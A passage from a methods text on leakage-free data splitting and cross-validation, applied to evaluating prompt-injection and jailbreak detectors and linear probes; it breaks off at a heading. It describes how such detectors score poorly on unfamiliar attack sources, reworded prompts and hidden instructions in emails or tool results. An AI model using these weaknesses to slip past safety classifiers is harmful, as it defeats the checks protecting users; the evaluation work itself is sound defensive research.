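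MMseqs2 can also build connected components. *Macroevolutionary dynamics of gene family gain and loss along multicellular eukaryotic lineages* uses this option to group more distant relatives. Lavertu and colleagues also used it when they compared MMseqs2 with Refnd, but a substantial share of test sequences still had a training sequence above the 50% limit. The option removes the problem in the three-prompt example, so the remaining leaks probably come from pairs that the fast search missed, never compared or scored differently.

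### GraphPart

GraphPart deletes cases until no link crosses between folds. Its four steps are:

1. Align every pair of sequences.
2. Link the most similar pairs first and merge their clusters, but refuse any merger that would make a cluster larger than a fold or give it more than one fold's share of any class.
3. Assign the clusters to folds so that the classes stay balanced.
4. Move a sequence to another fold if it has more links there than in its own, then delete the sequences with the most links across folds. Repeat until there are none.

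The size limit in step 2 prevents chains of linked sequences from joining the data into one large cluster, but it leaves some linked sequences in different clusters. Step 4 handles these by removing sequences in rounds. It removes few in the early rounds, because deleting one sequence with many links to other clusters can make it unnecessary to delete many others.

Teufel and colleagues tested GraphPart on eight datasets of 1,227 to 30,046 sequences. With exact alignments, it separated the folds perfectly. On the two RNA datasets, GraphPart kept more than 95% of the sequences, whereas thinning removed most of them. On some datasets, it kept over 50% more sequences than Hobohm 2, a standard thinning method that deletes sequences until no two that remain are linked. GraphPart can keep more because it allows closely related sequences in the same fold.

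GraphPart has two weaknesses. The time needed to align every pair grows with the square of the dataset's size, although a faster, slightly less reliable alignment option exists. At very low thresholds, step 4 can also delete an entire fold. Teufel and colleagues found that this happened only below the limits that researchers commonly use, 20% to 30% identity for proteins and 80% for RNA and DNA. But *QMAP* (Lavertu, Corbeil and Germain, 2026), a benchmark of peptides that kill bacteria, reports that GraphPart left an empty test set because the peptides were so similar to each other.

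GraphPart also lets the user mark cases to delete last, which is useful when positives are scarce. If an evaluator marks the positives, the program deletes negatives first wherever a link joins a positive and a negative. However, the negatives linked to positives are the hard negatives. Deleting many of them would make the test easier and the measured false positive rate too low, so the evaluator should count how many remain.

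### Independent-set methods

Petti and Eddy wanted to build benchmarks from thousands of protein families, each with its own training and test set. Their earlier method used connected components and failed on any family in which bridging sequences linked everything into one component. Their two new methods, Blue and Cobalt, adapt algorithms for finding independent sets, which are sets of points in a network with no links between them.

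Cobalt takes the sequences in random order and picks one of two sides for each with equal probability. It puts the sequence on that side unless the sequence has a link to one already on the other side. In that case, Cobalt puts it on the other side instead, or discards it if it has links to both sides. The larger side becomes the training set. Cobalt then thins the smaller side so that no two test sequences are more than, for example, 50% identical.

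In the three-prompt example, suppose the order is A, C, B and the coin puts A and C on different sides. B is linked to both, so Cobalt discards it and the split succeeds. If the order is A, B, C, then B has to join A and C has to join B, so there is no split. Running the method many times with different orders therefore helps. Blue also accounts for how many neighbours each choice would rule out, which makes it more successful but too slow for some families with over 50,000 sequences.

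The table shows the share of families that each method could split with a 25% limit on identity between training and test sequences. To count as split, small families needed at least 10 training and 2 test sequences, and large ones at least 400 and 20.

| Method | 12,340 small families | 9,827 large families |
|---|---|---|
| Blue, one run | 34.4% | 30.5% |
| Cobalt, one run | 29.0% | 28.4% |
| Connected components | 19.1% | 14.0% |
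| Random training set, then delete its relatives from the rest | 6.8% | 3.0% |
| Blue, best of 40 runs | 59.8% | 53.6% |
| Cobalt, best of 40 runs | 55.9% | 50.1% |

Even after 40 runs, more than 40% of families had no acceptable split. Petti and Eddy themselves say that Blue and Cobalt are also unsuitable for cross-validation, because repeated runs on one family give overlapping splits rather than separate folds.

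In the same paper, the four splitting methods used the same limits but produced tests of different difficulty. HMMER, a standard search program, scored best on the random splits and worst on those from connected components. This is probably mainly because connected components always put sequences that resemble nothing else in their family in the test set, whereas Blue and Cobalt do so half the time. The ranking of the four search programs that Petti and Eddy compared stayed about the same across the splits. A paper that reports only its similarity threshold, whichever program it used, therefore omits a detail that affects the absolute scores, though perhaps not which classifier comes first.

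### Refnd

Refnd uses an approximate search for each case's nearest neighbours instead of comparing all pairs, so its running time grows only a little faster than the number of cases. It can then use connected components or divide them further into communities, which are groups with many links inside them and few to other groups. After assigning communities to the training and test sets, it deletes every training case that still has a link to a test case. In the three-prompt example, if A and B were in the training set and C in the test set, Refnd would delete B.

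Lavertu and colleagues tested Refnd on 11,059 peptides with a limit of 50% identity between test and training peptides. In one random split, 1,494 test peptides were at least 80% identical to a training peptide, and only 231 were at or below 50%. With Refnd, nearly all test peptides were below the limit, except for a few that the approximate search had missed. A final exact comparison of test and training peptides would remove these. The QMAP benchmark does this, and none of its test peptides exceed the limit.

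The training, validation and test sets averaged 5,193, 1,436 and 2,241 peptides, about 8,870 in total, so Refnd had deleted about 20% of the data, although the paper describes the number of deleted cases as small. Losing a fifth of the negatives rarely matters, but it would be harmful to lose that share of the positives if there were only 100.

Deleting only training cases is an advantage when labels are rare because it keeps every positive in the test set. In cross-validation, an evaluator can start from the full dataset for each test fold and delete only the training cases linked to that fold. Each positive is still tested once, although it may be missing from training in some rounds. QMAP works similarly, with five fixed test sets and a program that removes cases related to each test set from a researcher's training data.

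### DataSAIL

DataSAIL sets no limit on the similarity of any one pair. Joeres, Blumenthal and Kalinina (2025), in *Data splitting to avoid information leakage with DataSAIL*, define leakage as the total similarity between cases in different folds:

L = Σ sim(x, x′), over all pairs x, x′ in different folds

The program looks for the split with the lowest L that keeps each fold's size and its share of each class within margins the user sets. Joeres and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-hard, so no known method can solve every large instance in a reasonable time. DataSAIL therefore approximates the solution by grouping the data into a fixed number of clusters, 50 in most of the experiments, and using a standard optimisation program to assign whole clusters to folds. On one dataset of molecules, using more than 150 clusters brought no further improvement.

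The three prompts show how this differs from a limit. If one prompt has to be the test set, the totals are:

| Test set | Similarities across the split | L |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.85 + 0.60 | 1.45 |
| B | 0.85 + 0.82 | 1.67 |
| C | 0.60 + 0.82 | 1.42 |

The best split by this measure uses C as the test set, which leaves B and C on opposite sides with a similarity of 0.82. DataSAIL keeps all three prompts, but an evaluator who needs every training-test pair to be below 0.8 can't rely on it.

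In Joeres, Blumenthal and Kalinina (2026), *Addendum*, the researchers compare DataSAIL with the splits that other teams had published along with their datasets. They divide L by the total similarity of all pairs. An ordinary random split into 80%, 10% and 10% separates 34% of pairs, so it should score about 0.34. DataSAIL scored lower than the recommended split on all 14 datasets in MoleculeNet, a collection of chemistry benchmarks. The reduction ranged from 6% to 56%. The other datasets contain pairs of molecules that bind to each other:

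| Dataset | Published split | DataSAIL |
|---|---|---|
| LP-PDBBind (proteins and small molecules) | 0.4484 | 0.4277 |
| PLINDER (proteins and small molecules) | 0.0678 | 0.0252 |
| Human "gold standard" (pairs of proteins) | 0.3642 | 0.0465 |
| PINDER (pairs of proteins) | 0.0068 | 0.0140 |

These results favour DataSAIL, but DataSAIL is designed to minimise L, and the other teams had different aims. The LP-PDBBind split, for example, guarantees that no training protein is more than 50% identical to a protein in the other sets. DataSAIL's slightly lower L doesn't show that its split is as safe against close relatives. Near-copies can also cross the split while adding little to L. Ten million pairs with a similarity of 0.1 contribute a million to L, while 1,000 near-copies at 0.95 contribute only 950.

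DataSAIL is unusual in handling data in which each case combines two things. Agent sessions are like this if each one pairs a user task with an attack. To test on new tasks and new attacks together, an evaluator has to drop the sessions that pair a new task with an old attack or an old task with a new attack. If the data contain every combination and the evaluator holds out 20% of the tasks and 20% of the attacks, 64% of sessions go to training, 4% go to testing and 32% are dropped. DataSAIL drops these mixed cases too, but it keeps every case when each one is a single item.

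According to DataSAIL's documentation page *Clustering*, users can supply their own table of similarities for any kind of data, not just biological data, so the program would work with embeddings of prompts.

### The programs compared

| Program | What goes in | What it guarantees | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CD-HIT, MMseqs2 | Protein, DNA or RNA sequences | At most, that each case resembles its cluster's representative | Nothing if whole clusters go to folds; all but the representatives if thinning |
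| GraphPart | Sequences, or any table of similarities | No pair above the threshold in different folds, if the alignments are exact | Cases with links across folds; under 5% on RNA |
| Blue, Cobalt | Aligned sequences from one family | No pair above the limit between training and test data, or above a second limit within the test data | Cases with links to both sides, and near-copies in the test set |
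| DataSAIL | Any data with a similarity or distance measure | Fold sizes and class shares within set margins, but no limit on any pair | Nothing for single items; mismatched cases for pairs |
| Refnd | Sequences, molecules, structures, or any data with a custom measure | No pair above the threshold, except those the search misses | Training cases with links to the test set; about 20% of all cases on peptides |

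A safety classifier's dataset with a few hundred positives and some thousands of negatives is small enough to compare every pair, so there is little reason to accept the errors of a fast search. Splitting by connected components is the simplest choice if the largest component fits easily into one fold. If it doesn't, deleting the training cases linked to each test fold loses the fewest test positives.

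### Grouping prompts by origin and similarity

Text datasets often come with partial information about where each text came from, and it makes sense to combine this with measured similarity. *Gate AI*, a developer's evaluation of its own detector for prompt injections and jailbreaks, puts two pieces of text in the same group if they are chunks of the same parent prompt, or if MinHash and LSH find a Jaccard similarity of about 0.8 or more between their five-character fragments. The union-find algorithm merges groups connected by either kind of link.

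Suppose an evaluator cuts a long document into two chunks, and the second chunk is nearly identical to a short prompt in another dataset. All three go into one fold, even though the first chunk shares almost no text with the prompt. This grouping is the same as finding connected components in a graph that links chunks of the same document and links near-identical texts. The evaluator could add other kinds of link, such as a shared user account or high cosine similarity, without changing the method, but each added kind makes long chains more likely.

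The developers say this key misses heavy paraphrase, switches of language, and encoded text, and they plan to add embeddings. In this evaluation every prompt fitted into one chunk, so the parent-prompt half of the key had no effect. More importantly, the developers used the grouped folds only as a check. The headline results, including a true positive rate of 95.4% at a false positive rate of 1.0%, come from folds that ignored the groups, so near-copies may have inflated them.

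The search for near-copies can also find conflicting labels. When a team combines public datasets, the same prompt can appear in two of them with opposite labels, and the developers send these conflicts to a person for relabelling. When positives are rare, this is worth doing even if the evaluator doesn't plan to split by similarity.

### Choosing the similarity threshold

A good start is to plot the result of step 6, the similarity of each test case to its nearest training case. For QMAP, Lavertu and colleagues compared a random split with a split at 60% identity:

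| Split | Median similarity to nearest training case | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 90.0% | 100.0% |
| 60% limit | 50.0% | 57.1% |

In the random split, half of the test peptides were at least 90% identical to a training peptide. A plot of these identities can also show that a random split is good enough. On two DNA datasets, Teufel and colleagues found that random folds were already well separated at a limit of 80%.

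The right similarity threshold also depends on how similar new cases will be to the training data once the classifier is in use. Lavertu and colleagues used PeptideAtlas, a collection about 200 times the size of their own, as a stand-in for the peptides that researchers might screen. For 99% of those peptides, the closest match in their own data was at most 61.5% identical, so they set the threshold at 60%. This argument is reasonable for screening natural peptides, but weaker for a researcher who makes small changes to known antibacterial peptides, because the new ones will be much closer to the training data. The later paper on Refnd suggests matching the whole distribution of similarities, not only its upper end.

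An operator of a chat service can make the same comparison with unlabeled recent conversations. But if only 1 conversation in 1,000 is positive, the plot shows almost only negatives. Attackers may copy a published jailbreak word for word while ordinary users all write differently, or they may reword everything. The operator therefore needs a separate plot for confirmed positives, preferably ones found without the classifier, which tends to find positives that resemble its training data.

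Any single threshold can be disputed, so it is best to repeat the evaluation at several. Lavertu and colleagues did this for a simple model that predicts how strongly a peptide acts against bacteria, using five random splits at each threshold. The correlation between predicted and measured strength rose steadily as they allowed more similar peptides in the training and test sets. The choice of threshold matters little if a classifier's score hardly changes over a wide range, but if the score changes a lot, readers need the results at every threshold tested to judge it.

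Part of any drop in performance at strict thresholds is unrelated to leakage. A strict threshold deletes more training cases or forces large clusters out of the training data, and a classifier trained on fewer and less varied examples will do worse on any test. In the Refnd study, Lavertu and colleagues corrected for the smaller training set by cutting the training sets of the other splits to the same size. The loss of variety is harder to correct, so evaluators should report the number of positives, the number of clusters they come from and the size of the largest cluster at each threshold.

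The check in step 6 covers only the similarity measure used to make the split. Two prompts with a Jaccard similarity below 0.8 may still be paraphrases of each other. Also plotting each test case's cosine similarity to its nearest training case, and reading the twenty or so closest pairs, takes little time and shows whether the split left in copies that the first measure can't detect.

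## Cross-validation when positives sit in few clusters

Keeping clusters whole stops leakage between folds, but it can leave some folds with few or no positives. Suppose a dataset has 960 unrelated negative prompts and 40 positive ones. The positives come from four jailbreak templates, which supplied 25, 6, 5 and 4 prompts. Ordinary stratification into five folds would put 8 positives in each fold but scatter each template's prompts over several folds. If each template's prompts stay together, at least one fold has no positives, because there are only four templates.

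Baygin and colleagues point out that, under grouping, the number of folds is limited by the number of groups containing positives, not by the number of positives. Another 100 positive prompts from the same four templates would still leave the fifth fold without any, but one from a new template could go there.

Using fewer folds removes the empty one but not the imbalance:

| Folds | Positives in each fold |
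|---|---|
| 5 | 25, 6, 5, 4, 0 |
| 4 | 25, 6, 5, 4 |
| 3 | 25, 9, 6 |
| 2 | 25, 15 |

In every row, 25 of the 40 test positives come from one template, and the classifier tested on them has trained on only 15 positives. Four folds is probably the best choice here because it gives a separate result for each template. Any confidence interval will still be very rough, since the cluster bootstrap has only four positive clusters to resample.

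### Stratified grouped cross-validation

Stratified grouped cross-validation looks for the most even class ratios that whole clusters allow. According to the reference page for scikit-learn's *sklearn.model_selection.StratifiedGroupKFold*, the program preserves the percentage of each class "as much as possible" without splitting a group. Comparing every possible assignment would take far too long for most datasets, so software usually places one cluster at a time:

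1. Count the positives and negatives in each cluster.
2. Sort the clusters so that those with the largest difference between the two counts come first. These are the hardest to place, and it helps to place them while the folds are still empty.
3. Try the next cluster in each fold in turn. For each trial, work out what share of all positives and what share of all negatives every fold would hold, and measure how much these shares vary between folds.
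4. Put the cluster in the fold that gives the least variation. If two folds tie, choose the one with fewer cases.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until every cluster has a fold.

With five folds, the method assigns the four templates first, each to an empty fold. It then spreads the negatives evenly, 192 to a fold. Prevalence in the folds is 11.5%, 3.0%, 2.5%, 2.0% and 0%, compared with 4% in the whole dataset. This is very uneven, but a method that ignored the labels would usually do worse. If each template went to a random fold, all four would land in different folds only 19% of the time, and otherwise at least two folds would have no positives.

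The procedure can also miss a more even split. With two folds and five positive clusters of 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4 cases, placing the largest first gives folds of 17 and 13 positives, although 8 + 7 and 6 + 5 + 4 would give 15 each. An evaluator with so few positive clusters can easily assign them by hand and let the program place the negatives.

Folds with equal numbers of positives can still differ in difficulty. One fold might hold 15 prompts from two crude templates and the other 15 prompts from three subtle ones, and recall would differ between them for that reason alone.

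### Why Gate AI changed its folds

*Gate AI* compares its detector's F1 on ordinary stratified folds with its F1 on grouped folds, and uses the gap to estimate leakage. An earlier version used plain grouping, which ignores labels. The class ratio varied between those grouped folds, so the gap reflected uneven ratios as well as leakage, and a later version switched to stratified grouping for that reason.

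The 40 positives show how large this second effect can be. Suppose there is no leakage at all, and the classifier has a true positive rate of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.01 in every fold. The F1 values below come from the expected counts:

| Fold | Positives | Negatives | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 192 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 6 | 192 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 5 | 192 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 4 | 192 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 0 | 192 | 0 |

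The average F1 is 0.65. If every fold had 8 positives, F1 would be 0.84 in each. An evaluator might blame leakage for the gap of 0.19, although the classifier's error rates are identical in both cases. Uneven folds can also change the classifier, because the class ratio in the training data varies from fold to fold.

The gap can reflect more than leakage, so the developers' claim that it now tracks leakage alone is too strong. Stratified grouping only approximates equal class ratios, and in this example it can't make them any more equal. The gap also includes any loss from less varied training data. Unequal class ratios are probably a minor problem in the developers' own data, since the 84.4% F1 they report for flagging every case implies that about 73% of their cases are attacks.

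### Clusters spread across folds

Some researchers use "cluster-based cross-validation" for a method with the opposite aim. *Comparing Cluster-Based Cross-Validation Strategies for Machine Learning Model Evaluation* (Spezia and Recamonde-Mendoza, 2025) tests several such methods on 20 datasets, ten of them imbalanced. The method it proposes finds clusters within each class, sorts the cases in each cluster by distance from its centre, and assigns them to the folds in turn. Similar cases tend to land in different folds, which is meant to make every fold representative of the whole dataset.

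Spezia and Recamonde-Mendoza trained four kinds of classifier on each dataset and compared each cross-validation estimate with a reference value for true performance. On the imbalanced datasets, they measured performance with F1. With ten folds, ordinary stratified cross-validation had the smallest bias in 30 of 40 combinations of dataset and classifier, and two versions of the cluster-based method had the smallest in 5 each. With two folds, ordinary stratification had the smallest bias in 11 of the 40 combinations, and one of the cluster-based versions had the smallest in 18. They conclude that ordinary stratification is the safe choice for imbalanced data.

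This conclusion doesn't apply to datasets with related cases, because the experiment couldn't detect leakage. The reference value was the average over 100 random stratified splits, each with 90% of the data for training. If a dataset contained near-copies, they would have inflated both the reference value and the cross-validation estimate, so the measured bias would still have been close to zero. A method that kept the near-copies together would have given a lower, more accurate estimate, but the difference would have counted as bias. The results do suggest that when cases are independent and there are ten folds, clustering them to make the folds more representative isn't worth the effort.

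### Combining flags across folds

After cross-validation, every case has been in a test fold once, so the evaluator can either calculate a metric in each fold and average the results, or add up the four outcome counts across folds and calculate the metric once. If the folds are of equal size, both methods give the same accuracy, but they can give different F1 scores.

Forman and Scholz, in *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies*, found three methods in use for computing F1 in cross-validation and showed how much their results can differ. Their first example is a text classifier tested on 1,504 documents, 15 of them positive, in four stratified folds. It found 14 of the 15 positives and produced 19 false positives, 18 of them in the last two folds. In their second example, with 16 positives, the classifier flagged nothing in one fold, so precision was undefined in that fold.

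| Method | First example | Second example |
|---|---|---|
| Add up the counts, then calculate F1 | 58% | 77% |
| Average the folds' F1, with 0 for an undefined fold | 69% | 67% |
| Average the folds' F1, skipping an undefined fold | 69% | 89% |
| Average precision and recall over folds, then calculate F1 | 73% | 68% |

To compare the methods' accuracy, they simulated ten-fold cross-validation on 1,000 cases a million times, using a classifier whose true F1 they had set. Computing F1 from the counts summed across folds was almost unbiased. Averaging the folds' F1 scores gave results that were too low, because when a fold has only a few positives, losing one true positive lowers its F1 by more than gaining one raises it. Skipping folds where F1 was undefined gave results that were too high when positives were very rare, because it removed the folds in which the classifier did worst.

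Forman and Scholz also point out that scoring a fold as zero whenever the classifier flags nothing penalises cautious classifiers, so studies that average F1 are biased towards classifiers with more false positives.

Adding up the counts also solves the problem with the four templates. The five folds together have 36 true positives, 4 misses and about 10 false flags, so F1 is 0.84, the same as with even folds. The fold without positives still contributes 192 negatives to the estimate of the false positive rate.

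The simulation assumed that the classifier was equally good in every fold, which is unlikely when each fold holds a different template. Suppose the classifier finds 24 of the 25 prompts from the large template, but only 3 of 6, 2 of 5 and 1 of 4 from the others. Pooling all the prompts gives a recall of 30/40, or 75%, while averaging the four templates' recalls gives 53%. Baygin and colleagues explain that these figures measure different things. The 75% is relevant if future attacks use templates in the same proportions. For an attack from a randomly chosen new template, 53% is the better estimate, though four templates are far too few to make it precise. With so few clusters, it is best to report the result for each one.

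### Combining scores across folds

ROC AUC needs scores instead of flags, and this causes a different problem. Each fold has its own classifier, trained on different data, and a score of 0.6 from one classifier may mean something else from another. Suppose there are two folds with one positive and one negative each:

| Fold | Positive's score | Negative's score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1 |
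| 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Both, pooled | 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.6 and 0.2 | 0.75 |

Each classifier ranks the cases in its own fold perfectly. But pooling the scores also compares the positive in fold 2 with the negative in fold 1, and the positive has the lower score (0.5 against 0.6). One of the four positive-negative pairs is now in the wrong order, so AUC falls to 0.75.

Forman and Scholz observed the same effect on real text with 38 positives. The AUCs in four folds were 96%, 91%, 94% and 87%, which average 92%, but the pooled AUC was 80%. They recommend averaging, and pooling only if the researcher wants to penalise classifiers whose scores aren't comparable across folds. Baygin and colleagues prefer the pooled curve because it is more transparent. Forman and Scholz have the better argument when the aim is to measure ranking, because an operator will use one final classifier and never compare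 scores from two.

Averaging has its own weakness when positives are in few clusters. A fold without positives has no AUC, and Forman and Scholz warn that software may stop with an error, skip the fold or silently enter a zero. A fold with 4 positives also counts as much as one with 25. An alternative is to count pairs within each fold and add them up:

within-fold AUC = correctly ranked pairs in all folds / positive-negative pairs in all folds

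Both members of a pair come from the same fold, so their scores are always comparable. A fold without positives adds no pairs. In the two-fold example, the result is 2/2, or 1. As with recall, the large template has the most influence, so the AUC for each template belongs in the report too.

The evaluator should also calculate average precision separately in each fold. Prevalence ranges from 2.0% to 11.5% in the folds that have positives, so the evaluator should first adjust each fold to the same stated prevalence.

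### The bias in leave-one-out cross-validation

Researchers with few positives often use leave-one-out cross-validation, which holds out one case at a time and trains on the rest. It wastes very little data, but it doesn't prevent leakage from training cases related to the held-out one.

It also has a less obvious bias, described in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (Austin, Pe'er and Korem, 2024). Suppose two of ten cases are positive, and a model ignores the held-out case's features and predicts the share of positives in its training data.

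| Held-out case | Positives left for training | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 1 of 9 | 0.11 |
| Negative | 2 of 9 | 0.22 |

When cases are held out one at a time, a model that predicts only the share of positives in its training data gives every positive a lower score than every negative, because holding out a positive lowers that share. The label of the held-out case has leaked into the class ratio of the training data. The pooled AUC is therefore 0, although an uninformative model should get 0.5. A model that predicted the negative of the training share would get an AUC of 1.

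This bias affects real classifiers because their predictions tend to lean towards the average of the training labels. Austin and colleagues tested this on random data, where the correct AUC is 0.5. Logistic regression had an average AUC of 0.23. Random forests and a nearest-neighbour method were much less affected, at 0.48. The bias also occurs when several cases are held out at a time, and is then worse if one class is rare.

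Their correction is to drop one more training case, chosen at random from those with the opposite label to the test case. In the example, this always leaves 1 positive and 7 negatives for training, so every prediction is 1/8 and the AUC is 0.5. Stratified folds work equally well if their class ratios are exactly the same, but approximate stratification leaves some of the bias.

Austin and colleagues applied the correction to 49 public datasets, each reduced to 50 cases. The median AUC of logistic regression rose from 0.74 to 0.81. On several datasets the uncorrected AUC was 0, while no corrected AUC was below 0.4. In four analyses based on published medical studies, the gains were only 0.005 to 0.021. They call the correction low-risk, and losing one positive in 40 is trivial, but with two positives the correction discards half of them whenever the test case is negative.

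The bias can also lead to choosing too little regularization, the penalty that keeps a model's weights small. A heavily regularized model makes predictions close to the average, so leave-one-out makes it look worse than it is. In data on side effects of a cancer treatment, ordinary leave-one-out gave its best AUC, 0.817, with weak regularization. The corrected version gave its best AUC, 0.845, with a penalty at least 10,000 times as strong.

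Austin and colleagues advise against rescaling the predictions afterwards as an easier remedy. With a nearest-neighbour model on random data, rescaling pushed AUC above 0.8 when one class was rare.

The same bias affects grouped folds if their scores are pooled. The training data are 1.9% positive when the fold with the large template is held out, and 5.0% positive when the fold without positives is held out. A model that always predicts the percentage of positives in its training data would give its lowest scores to the 25 positives in the large-template fold, and its pooled AUC over the five folds would be 0.24. Its within-fold AUC would be 0.5, as it should be, because all the cases in a fold get the same prediction. Dropping cases to equalise the percentage of positives across training sets would lose too many positives here.

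### Nested cross-validation

Nested cross-validation lets an evaluator choose between settings without using the test folds, by repeating the whole selection inside each training set. With related cases, it works as follows:

1. Hold out one outer fold, made of whole clusters.
2. Divide the remaining clusters into inner folds, again keeping each one whole.
3. For each candidate setting, train on all the inner folds but one and test on the one left out, until each inner fold has served as the test. Select features and fit any rescaling afresh each time, using only the inner training data.
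4. Choose the best setting by a rule fixed in advance, and choose the threshold from the scores of the inner test cases.
5. Retrain with that setting on all the data outside the outer fold.
6. Apply the classifier and threshold once to the outer fold, and record the flags.
7. Repeat for each outer fold, then add up the counts.

The inner folds have to be grouped by template as well. If positives from the same template are spread across inner folds, a classifier that memorises wording will do best in step 3, because every inner test positive shares a template with positives in the inner training data. The outer test will then show how badly that classifier does on a new template. This result is free of leakage, but the evaluator has chosen a poor classifier when a better one was available.

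Leakage can also distort the choice of threshold. Negatives that resemble training negatives tend to get unusually low scores, so a threshold that keeps false alarms within the limit on them may be too low for unfamiliar negatives. Gate AI's evaluation has this problem. Its developers set aside 15% of each training set to choose the threshold and decide when to stop training, but they stratified this inner split without grouping it, even in the run with grouped outer folds.

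The classifier retrained in step 5 may also score cases on a slightly different scale from the inner classifiers used to set the threshold. An evaluator with plenty of negatives can avoid this problem by keeping some negative clusters out of step 5 and setting the threshold from the retrained classifier's scores on those clusters.

The number of classifiers to train is

outer folds × (inner folds × candidate settings + 1)

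Nested cross-validation with four outer folds, three inner folds and 20 candidates requires 244 training runs, which is easy for probes. The number grows quickly with larger searches. Baygin and colleagues calculate that five settings with four values each make 1,024 combinations, and that testing them all with ten outer and five inner folds would take 51,210 runs. Trying 100 random combinations instead would take 5,010.

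With four templates, the shortage of positives is a bigger constraint than computing time. When the large template is in the outer test fold, only 15 positives remain for the inner folds, in clusters of 6, 5 and 4. Each inner classifier trains on 9 to 11 positives, and the choice among 20 settings may depend on one or two prompts. The chosen setting will probably differ between outer folds, a sign that the selection is unstable.

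The results of nested cross-validation reflect the whole selection procedure, including this instability. To build the final classifier, the evaluator runs the same selection once more on all the data and uses the outer results to estimate how well it will perform. An evaluator who fixes the features, settings and threshold rule before seeing the data doesn't need the inner loop to choose them. When the positives come from only four templates, a simple classifier with settings taken from earlier work is often the better choice.

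## How much test scores fall when related cases are kept apart

One way to measure leakage is to test the same kind of classifier on a random split and then on a split that keeps related cases together in either the training set or the test set. Five recent evaluations of safety classifiers attempted a comparison like this. In some tests the score barely changed, while in others a classifier that was near-perfect on the random split did no better than chance on the second. Differences in ROC AUC below are in points of 0.01.

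### Malicious prompts from an unfamiliar dataset

Fomin trained linear probes on the 18 datasets described earlier and tested them in two ways. The first was stratified five-fold cross-validation. The second was leave-one-dataset-out cross-validation, which trains on all the datasets but one, scores the prompts in the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset. Two of the datasets share a system prompt and an attack goal, so Fomin merged them, which left 17 rounds.

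| Language model under the probe | ROC AUC, ordinary cross-validation | ROC AUC, leave-one-dataset-out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Fomin reports gaps of 8.0 to 16.5 points, although the last row of the table implies 16.9. The four probes look equally good under ordinary cross-validation, but the two Qwen probes are clearly worse on unfamiliar datasets. Fomin chose the layer to probe in each model by its leave-one-dataset-out accuracy, so even the lower scores may be slightly too high.

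Six of the datasets have official test sets, which allow a comparison for each source. The two columns use different samples of prompts, so small differences between them mean little.

| Dataset | Accuracy on its official test set | Accuracy with the whole dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| enron | 99.2% | 82.6% |
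| deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| safeguard | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The Enron dataset is an archive of ordinary company email and contains no attacks, so every error in its row is a false positive. The false positive rate rose from 0.8% to 17.4% when the probe had never trained on Enron emails. On the chat service's 999,000 harmless conversations, those rates would produce about 8,000 and 174,000 false flags, respectively.

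Part of the gap in ROC AUC may come from pooling. Eleven of the 17 datasets contain only one class, so ROC AUC can't be computed for them separately, and Fomin had to pool the scores of 17 different probes. Forman and Scholz found that pooling lowers ROC AUC when classifiers score on different scales. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across the datasets, which suggests that the scales differed. But the accuracies above don't depend on pooling, and most of them also fell sharply.

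### What it is worth to recognise the dataset

Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only benign ones. Together, these eleven supply 61% of the prompts. A classifier that recognises one of these sources can label its prompts correctly without judging whether they are malicious.

A classifier that cannot recognize attacks could still score well in ordinary cross-validation if it could always identify which dataset a prompt comes from. It would give each prompt a score equal to the share of malicious prompts in that dataset. An Enron email would score 0, a prompt from the all-malicious AdvBench would score 1, and a prompt from qualifire, which is 40% malicious, would score 0.40. With the dataset sizes that Fomin reports, this classifier would have a ROC AUC of 0.97. It would be useless on a dataset that was not in its training data, because it would have no share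 to look up.

The inputs to real probes contain information about which dataset a prompt came from. Fomin trained a separate classifier to identify the dataset, and it was right for 89% of prompts using the raw activations and 97% using features from a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a network that re-expresses activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once.

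Single-class datasets can't fully explain the gap, because it still averaged 12.5 points, weighted by size, on five datasets with a real mixture of both classes. Attacks within one dataset often share a style or a method of construction, and a probe can learn those features without learning what makes a prompt malicious.

Fomin also looked for individual features that might cause the gap. Of the 50 autoencoder features with the most weight in the Llama classifier, 14 lost at least half their weight when one of the datasets was left out. Deleting all 14 changed the average ROC AUC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that these features cause the gap.

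Leaving out one dataset doesn't remove everything related to it from the training data, so even 0.912 may be too high for a truly new source. An audit of the collection found 10.5% exact duplicates across datasets, all of them benign. When one benign dataset is the test set, the copies in the others are still in the training data, although Fomin writes that leave-one-dataset-out testing eliminates this leak. Attack datasets can also resemble each other. AdvBench and HarmBench are both collections of harmful requests, and when Fomin held out both together instead of one at a time, accuracy on them fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. The same change lowered accuracy by less than one point for hidden instructions in emails, code and tool results.

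### Seven fixes that didn't close the gap

Fomin tried seven methods to stop probes from learning the source, six on Llama and one (the last in the table) on Gemma.

| Method | Change in leave-one-dataset-out accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| Train against a second network that tries to guess the dataset | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
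| Weight prompts by the inverse of their dataset's size | −1.0 |
| Weight prompts by the inverse square root of that size | −0.5 |
| Balance the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Balance the classes within each dataset | 0.0 |
| Delete 22 features that depend on the dataset | +0.7 |

The most informative failure was removing the 16 directions that identify the dataset. Removing 16 random directions lowered the score by only 0.02 points on average, so the directions that identify the dataset also help to identify attacks. Removing these directions raised accuracy by 21.4 points on LLMail, a set of attacks hidden in emails, but lowered it by 34.4 points on InjecAgent, which hides attacks in the results of software tools. The method is therefore not much help to an operator who doesn't know which kind of attack to expect.

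Fomin tuned these methods only moderately, so better settings may exist. The first method in particular was unstable from one training run to the next. But four of the seven methods rebalance the data in some way, and none of them raised accuracy, so the gap isn't simply due to unbalanced data.

### A commercial detector

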